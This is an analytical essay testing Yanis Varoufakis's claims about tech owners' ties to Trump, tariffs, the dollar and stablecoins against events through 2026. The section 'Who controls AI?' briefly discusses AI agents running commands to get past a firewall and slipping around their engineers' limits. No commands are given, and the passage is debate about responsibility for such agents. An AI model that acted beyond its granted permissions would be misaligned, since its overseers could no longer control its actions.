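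Henry Farrell, a political scientist, says the technology owners and Trump's movement came together because they had the same enemies, and he treats neither side as dominant. The owners resented the Biden administration for snubbing them (it left Musk out of an electric-vehicle event in 2021), and they hated unions and employees who told them how to run their companies. Since the election, he thinks, fear and self-interest have mattered more than ideology. Trump rewards friends and punishes enemies more freely than earlier presidents did, so the owners compete for his favour like nobles at the court of Louis XIV.

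Farrell's account fits the events best. He gave the interview soon after Musk's departure and predicted that the alliance would continue without depending on one man. Unlike techlordism, his account also explains why many people in Silicon Valley only grumbled about Trump's cuts to basic science, on which their industry relies. Each feared that a rival would get the next deal. Varoufakis can fairly answer that he never thought Musk the most important of the tech owners, and that a class can gain from a president who bullies its members, but he would still have to give up the phrase "nothing more than a useful tool".

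### Who controls AI?

Varoufakis applied the same distrust to warnings about AI on the September 16, 2026 episode of *The Econoclasts*. He argued that the main danger is that AI gives more economic, political and military power to people who already have it. Avjîn (2026) summarises the discussion in *Ya yapay zeka kontrolden çıkarsa?*, written for the Turkish-language newspaper Yeni Özgür Politika.

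Varoufakis gives the example of a chatbot that can list the commands for getting past a firewall. A person who types them in has made the decision to do so. An AI agent can run the commands itself, but only because engineers gave it permission, and they could have blocked some commands or required human approval. He therefore wants to ask why people gave the system that power, instead of why the AI got out of control. He makes a similar point about the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed many children. He says that blaming an AI for choosing the wrong target hides the role of the people who built the system and made the final decision.

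This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't remove the danger he wants to play down. Engineers can be to blame for an agent that gets around its limits, but the agent may still do things that none of them intended or can stop, which gives anyone concerned about who controls AI another reason to worry.

He is also suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation, especially of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He thinks large companies want regulation more to keep newcomers out than to restrain themselves. Münchau was milder, and told him that Amodei might be sincere but couldn't be separated from his company's interests. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) similarly argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse to entrench American labs.

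A reader can check the suspicion by looking at whom a proposed rule would burden. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law that puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small newcomer would have fewer duties under that law than Anthropic, so Varoufakis's explanation doesn't explain that endorsement. It would be more convincing for a licence that every developer had to buy.

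## How does he explain Trump's tariffs and stablecoins, and have events borne him out?

A month after Trump's inauguration, Varoufakis (2025) argued in *Donald Trump’s economic masterplan* that the tariffs were the first step of a worldwide plan, and that Trump's centrist critics had mistaken them for a frenzy that would fizzle out. He disliked the plan but thought it was "solid", albeit "inherently risky".

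### The plan he attributes to Trump

The plan starts from a complaint about the dollar. When Americans buy European or Asian goods, dollars pile up abroad. Foreign central banks keep them, because no other currency is as safe a reserve, and lend them to the US government by buying its debt (Treasuries). Holding the dollars instead of swapping them for their own currencies keeps the dollar strong, which makes American exports expensive and imports cheap. The US government benefits, since foreign lenders help pay for its deficits and its military. But in Varoufakis's reading, Trump believes the arrangement hurts American factory workers and that foreigners may one day panic and sell their dollar assets.

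Trump therefore wants a cheaper dollar that everyone still holds as a reserve. Markets won't produce both, so he uses tariffs to frighten foreign central banks into doing it.

In the first phase they cut interest rates. That makes their currencies less attractive, and the fall in those currencies offsets the tariff. Suppose a European product costs €100 and a euro costs $1.10, so an American importer pays $110. A 10% tariff raises the bill to $121. If the euro then falls to $1.00, the product costs $100 plus a $10 tariff, so the importer again pays $110 and the US Treasury collects $10 of it. Europeans bear the loss, because their euros now buy less abroad.

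In the second phase Trump negotiates with one country at a time, offering lower tariffs and military protection. In return, Asian governments have to sell some of their short-term dollar assets and buy their own currencies. The eurozone has to exchange its long-term American bonds for even longer ones, let German factories move to the United States and buy more American weapons. Countries that refuse keep paying the tariff.

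The dollar must rise in the first phase to offset the tariff's effect on American prices, then fall in the second to help exporters. If the euro climbed to $1.20 while the 10% tariff stayed in place, the €100 product would cost $132. Varoufakis seems to lose track of this when he lists as a risk that the dollar may not fall far enough to cancel the tariffs' effect on American prices. A falling dollar would raise those prices further.

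He had been more sceptical three months earlier. A week after the election, Varoufakis (2024) argued that Trump could not help workers with tariffs and also keep share and property prices high, because those prices depend on the dollars that foreign exporters send back. Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, shared his doubts about tariffs but called nearly everything else in the article wrong. Varoufakis had written that American factories fell behind German and Japanese ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and that most Americans can barely afford the necessities. Boudreaux answered that Americans still produce more per hour than Germans or Japanese, and that even poor Americans are rich by historical standards. He added that trade deficits are matched by foreign investment, which gives workers better tools.

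Boudreaux is probably right about poverty. But his productivity figures cover the whole economy, including software and finance, so they can't show how the factories compared. And foreign money gives workers better tools only when it pays for new equipment. Varoufakis complains that much of it bought government debt and existing buildings.

### The Nixon Shock

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. The next day, in *Will the Trump Shock prove as momentous as the Nixon Shock?*, Varoufakis (2025) compared them with Richard Nixon's decision in August 1971 to end the dollar's link to gold. Nixon also hurt America's allies on purpose, and American power grew along with American deficits. Varoufakis concluded that such a shock can achieve its aims while leaving most people worse off. He thought it would need support from both parties, as Nixon's had when Jimmy Carter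 put Paul Volcker in charge of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

He sees a difference in method, since Nixon let currency markets push the dollar down and Trump relies on tariffs. But Nixon used a tariff too. According to From Arse to Elbow's *The Trump Shock* (2025), a post on a British blog, he put a temporary surcharge of 10% on imports, which lasted until December 1971. He dropped it when the other rich countries agreed to raise their currencies against the dollar, by about 17% for Japan and 14% for West Germany. That is very close to the bargain Varoufakis expected Trump to seek, so he overlooked the best precedent for his own theory. (The new exchange rates collapsed in early 1973.)

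Varoufakis also traces the cloudalists back to 1971. In a November interview (Yaşar, *Yanis Varoufakis Medyascope’a konuştu (2)*, 2026), he said that technofeudalism grew inside the neoliberal order like a cuckoo chick in another bird's nest. After the crash of 2008, central banks created trillions to rescue the financiers. Most large companies used the cheap money to buy back their own shares, but Bezos, Musk and a few others spent it on server farms, cables and AI laboratories.

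### What happened to the dollar

The first phase did not go as Varoufakis described. The European Central Bank cut its main rate from 3% to 2% in the first half of 2025, though falling inflation gave it good reason to anyway. But the euro rose, from $1.04 the day after Trump's inauguration to $1.18 at the end of June. A €100 product that had cost $104 in January now cost $118, or about $130 with the 10% tariff that most European goods then faced. Some exporters set their prices in dollars, so buyers didn't see the whole increase, but the exchange rate added to the tariff's effect instead of cancelling it.

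Trump did get a cheaper dollar for a while, but apparently because his policies made investors nervous, not because of a deal with central banks. Most of the fall has since reversed. The euro was down to $1.0812 on December 3, 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Devisen* (2026). The Irish Times' *The mighty dollar is back* (2026) attributes the dollar's recovery to expectations of higher American interest rates and to the AI boom, which would mean that the tech owners' own boom is helping to undo the cheap dollar.

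The other aim, to make long-term borrowing cheap for the US government, has failed so far. The yield on ten-year Treasuries, the interest the government pays to borrow for ten years, was about 4.6% when Trump took office. On October 1, 2026, it reached its highest level since 2002 and stood near 5.3%, according to Reuters' *Dollar hits 17-month high versus euro as bond selloff lifts yields* (2026). Varoufakis could fairly say that the plan didn't allow for a war with Iran, which pushed up oil prices and inflation. Inflation has also reversed the direction of European interest rates, and markets expect the European Central Bank to raise them in December, according to Ivanov's *Euro at 20-month low vs dollar* (2026).

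In the second phase of the plan Varoufakis attributes to Trump, Asian governments sell dollars to buy their own currencies. Japan has come closest to doing this. The American government acted with Tokyo in 2026 to support the yen, and Tokyo spent 11.7 trillion yen (about $73 billion) that spring on the same goal. But Japan had its own reasons, because a weak yen makes imported fuel more expensive, and the yen had lost its gains by early June, according to Reuters' *Dollar scales two-month peak as Fed hike bets ramp up* (2026).

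Varoufakis had also warned that China might turn the BRICS, a group of large developing economies, into a rival monetary system built on the yuan. In a September interview, *L'UE est finie et la Chine peut désormais déconnecter l'économie américaine* (Diesen, 2026), he said he now thinks China is building the infrastructure for such a system but is in no hurry to use it.

### Who paid the tariffs, and what did Trump get for them?

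Varoufakis wrote that the countries facing tariffs would in effect pay them. If so, exporters would have cut their pre-tariff dollar prices, but they hardly did. Mary Amiti and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American companies and consumers bore 94% of the cost in the first eight months of 2025 and 86% in November. The Kiel Institute, a German research centre, put the American share at 96%.

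He was better at predicting the negotiations. Trump did deal with governments one at a time, and most of them gave way. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its goods. It also said it would buy $750 billion of American energy and more American weapons, and that its companies would invest $600 billion. Japan also accepted 15% and promised $550 billion of investment. But neither deal committed anyone to the most important parts of the plan, a stronger currency and a swap of bonds for longer-term ones. South Korea's deal addressed its currency only by capping its cash investment at $20 billion a year, so that the payments would not push down the won.

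On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency-powers law behind most of these tariffs did not authorise them. Trump lost the ability to threaten any country with immediate tariffs of any size, which was the main source of pressure in Varoufakis's account. The ruling also contradicts Varoufakis's claim that Trump could spend tariff money as he liked because Congress controls only tax revenue. The Court treated tariffs as taxes, which are for Congress to impose.

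Trump has kept tariffs going by using other laws, though the process is slower. He first imposed a temporary tariff under a statute that allows at most 15% for 150 days. In March his officials began investigating subsidies in China, the European Union and 14 other economies, and by late November they were preparing new tariffs on most of those economies' exports, according to Raw Story's *Trump's economy runs on a 'logical insanity' hiding in plain sight* (2026).

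Four days after the ruling, Varoufakis and Münchau argued on their podcast that tariffs and court cases were distracting the world from Big Tech's power to hold the West to ransom (UnHerd, *Trump's tariffs are a dangerous distraction*, 2026). A year earlier, Varoufakis had scolded others for not taking the tariffs seriously enough. The new view fits his theory of cloudalists much better, because his February 2025 article never mentioned cloud capital. He first brought the technology owners into his articles on the plan in April 2025, at the end of the comparison with Nixon, where he predicted that cloud capital would merge with finance.

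### How stablecoins enter the plan

A stablecoin is a digital token whose private issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar. The issuer takes a dollar for each token, puts the money into safe dollar assets such as Treasuries and keeps the interest. Varoufakis suggested in *Crypto’s role in Trump’s economic masterplan (with special emphasis on stablecoins)* (March 2025) that Trump would press foreign holders of dollars to swap them for these tokens. He gave the example of Japanese institutions, which hold more than $1 trillion. The swap would put more dollars on the market, lowering the dollar's value without strengthening the euro or the yuan as a rival reserve currency. The issuers would buy long-dated Treasuries, which would hold down the government's borrowing costs.

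Yves Smith, who runs the finance blog Naked Capitalism, republished the article, and a reader asked how buying a token backed by Treasuries could weaken the dollar more than buying Treasuries directly. It can't. The dollar falls when people sell dollars for another currency. Here the Japanese institution gives $100 to the issuer, the issuer gives $100 to someone selling a Treasury, and nobody has bought any yen. Even the effect on government debt depends on what the buyer gave up:

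| Given up for $100 of tokens | Demand for US government debt | Value of the dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasuries | No change, since the buyer sells $100 and the issuer buys $100 | No change |
| Dollars in a bank account | Up to $100 more | Little change |
| Argentine pesos | Up to $100 more | Rises, because someone must buy dollars with the pesos |

Most of Japan's official dollar reserves are already in Treasuries, so its government would belong in the top row. It would also give up interest by moving reserves into tokens, about $5.3 billion a year for every $100 billion at October's ten-year yield.

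People in countries with weak currencies have a much better reason to buy stablecoins, and their purchases push the dollar up. Reason's *Donald Trump Is Not the Bitcoin President* quotes Trump as also claiming that stablecoins are "really strengthening the dollar", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting them to increase demand for Treasuries. Varoufakis was therefore right about the government's interest in selling debt, but probably wrong that stablecoins were a way to devalue the dollar. Issuers' purchases of Treasuries are also still modest. By his own figures, they bought $40 billion in 2024, in a market worth $29 trillion.

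### What the GENIUS Act allows

Varoufakis correctly described Trump's policy on central bank digital currencies, which are digital money issued by a central bank, but he attributed it to the wrong law. In early June 2025, he wrote in *Trump Wants Big Tech to Own the Dollar* (Varoufakis, 2025) that the GENIUS Act, the main American law on stablecoins, prohibits these currencies. He had not yet seen the final draft. The act Trump signed on July 18, 2025, which takes effect by January 18, 2027, at the latest, contains no such ban. An executive order Trump issued in January 2025 had already forbidden federal agencies to create a digital dollar. On July 17, the House of Representatives passed a separate bill to make that ban permanent.

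His March claim about long-dated debt also conflicts with the law, which lets issuers hold Treasuries as reserves only if they mature within 93 days. By June, Varoufakis (2025) had changed his account, writing in *The stablecoin time bomb hidden in Trump's GENIUS act* that issuers typically buy short-term Treasury bills. He expected money to leave banks for stablecoins, which would lower the interest on those bills and raise long-term rates. This account is closer to the law, but higher long-term rates would defeat the purpose he had given stablecoins in March, which was to make long-term borrowing cheaper.

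Varoufakis mainly fears a run on stablecoins. An issuer earns more if it buys riskier assets or creates tokens with nothing behind them, and if holders begin to doubt it, they will all ask for their dollars at once. He mentions Circle, the second-largest issuer, which had $3.3 billion in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in 2023. Circle's token fell below 90 cents before the American authorities protected the bank's depositors. He thinks a run on a $2 trillion market could do more damage than subprime mortgages did in 2007.

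The law reduces this danger more than he allows. It requires full reserves and monthly reports that an accounting firm must examine. It also limits state regulation to issuers with up to $10 billion of tokens, not $50 billion as he wrote. But issuers may still keep reserves in bank deposits too large for insurance to cover, as Circle did, and token holders have no deposit insurance of their own. A large issuer facing a run would also have to sell Treasury bills quickly, which could spread the trouble to other holders of those bills.

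Varoufakis calls the prospect of private companies issuing stablecoins with the government's implicit backing "monetary feudalism", and he imagines Musk issuing an "X Coin". The law makes that harder than he suggests. A listed company whose main business isn't finance, or a subsidiary of one, needs unanimous approval from a committee of senior regulators to issue a stablecoin. X was privately owned when the law passed, but it appears to need that approval now that its parent company, SpaceX, is listed.

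The phrase also doesn't fit today's stablecoin issuers well. Tether, the largest, made about $13 billion in 2024 with around a hundred employees, by collecting interest that it doesn't pass on to its customers. That may be a rent, but it isn't cloud rent, because Tether doesn't need to change anyone's behaviour to earn it. Varoufakis's example of Uber fits better. He says Uber is developing a stablecoin so that it can keep the money it now pays financial companies to handle payments. X's slow move into payments could serve the same purpose.

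### Can Trump be both strategist and tool?

Smith doubted that Trump had a plan. Introducing Varoufakis's *Crypto’s Role in Trump’s Economic Masterplan*, she wrote that Trump is "all tactics, no strategy". She thought that if his crypto policy had the result Varoufakis expected, it would be by accident. Crypto investors had given a lot of money to Trump's campaign, and his family was making money from crypto, so he had simpler reasons to help the industry.

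The best reply to Smith is that the economist Stephen Miran had set out such a plan in a paper published in November 2024. It described how a president could use tariffs, with currency movements absorbing much of the cost, and then negotiate a weaker dollar and persuade foreign governments to swap their Treasuries for much longer-term bonds. Trump made Miran chair of his Council of Economic Advisers and later put him on the Federal Reserve's board. Miran presented the ideas as options, not as Trump's policy. His paper shows that Varoufakis did not invent the plan, but the trade deals suggest that Trump never seriously pursued its currency half, so Smith's reading fits the record better on that point.

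Varoufakis soon moved away from the masterplan. In April 2025 he called Trump a tool of the cloudalists and described their losses from his tariffs as "a tiny price to pay" for what they would gain. In the longer version of that piece, which ZNetwork reproduces as *Trump and the triumph of the technolords*, he wrote of Trump's "tariff delusions", although only weeks earlier he had called the same tariffs part of a solid plan.

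Part of this conflict is easy to resolve, because what Trump intends and who benefits are separate questions. The day after the "tool" article, Varoufakis posted the summary of a radio interview, *Discussing Trump’s Economic Masterplan with David Marr, on ABC Late Night Live* (2025). It describes Trump as having his own plan, which also lets the "tech bros" make a lot of money. That position is coherent, but two contradictions remain, because a president with his own plan is more than a tool and a plan that rests on delusions isn't solid.

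The tariffs have also cost the technology owners less than Varoufakis assumed, because Trump exempted AI data centres. The journalist Derek Thompson calls this absurd, since Trump says tariffs will revive the economy but spares the industry he most wants to help. The exemption also works against the masterplan, because imported chips and servers add to the trade deficit that the plan was meant to shrink. One explanation is that the technology owners can get their way when their interests clash with Trump's tariffs, but Trump may simply want the data centres himself.
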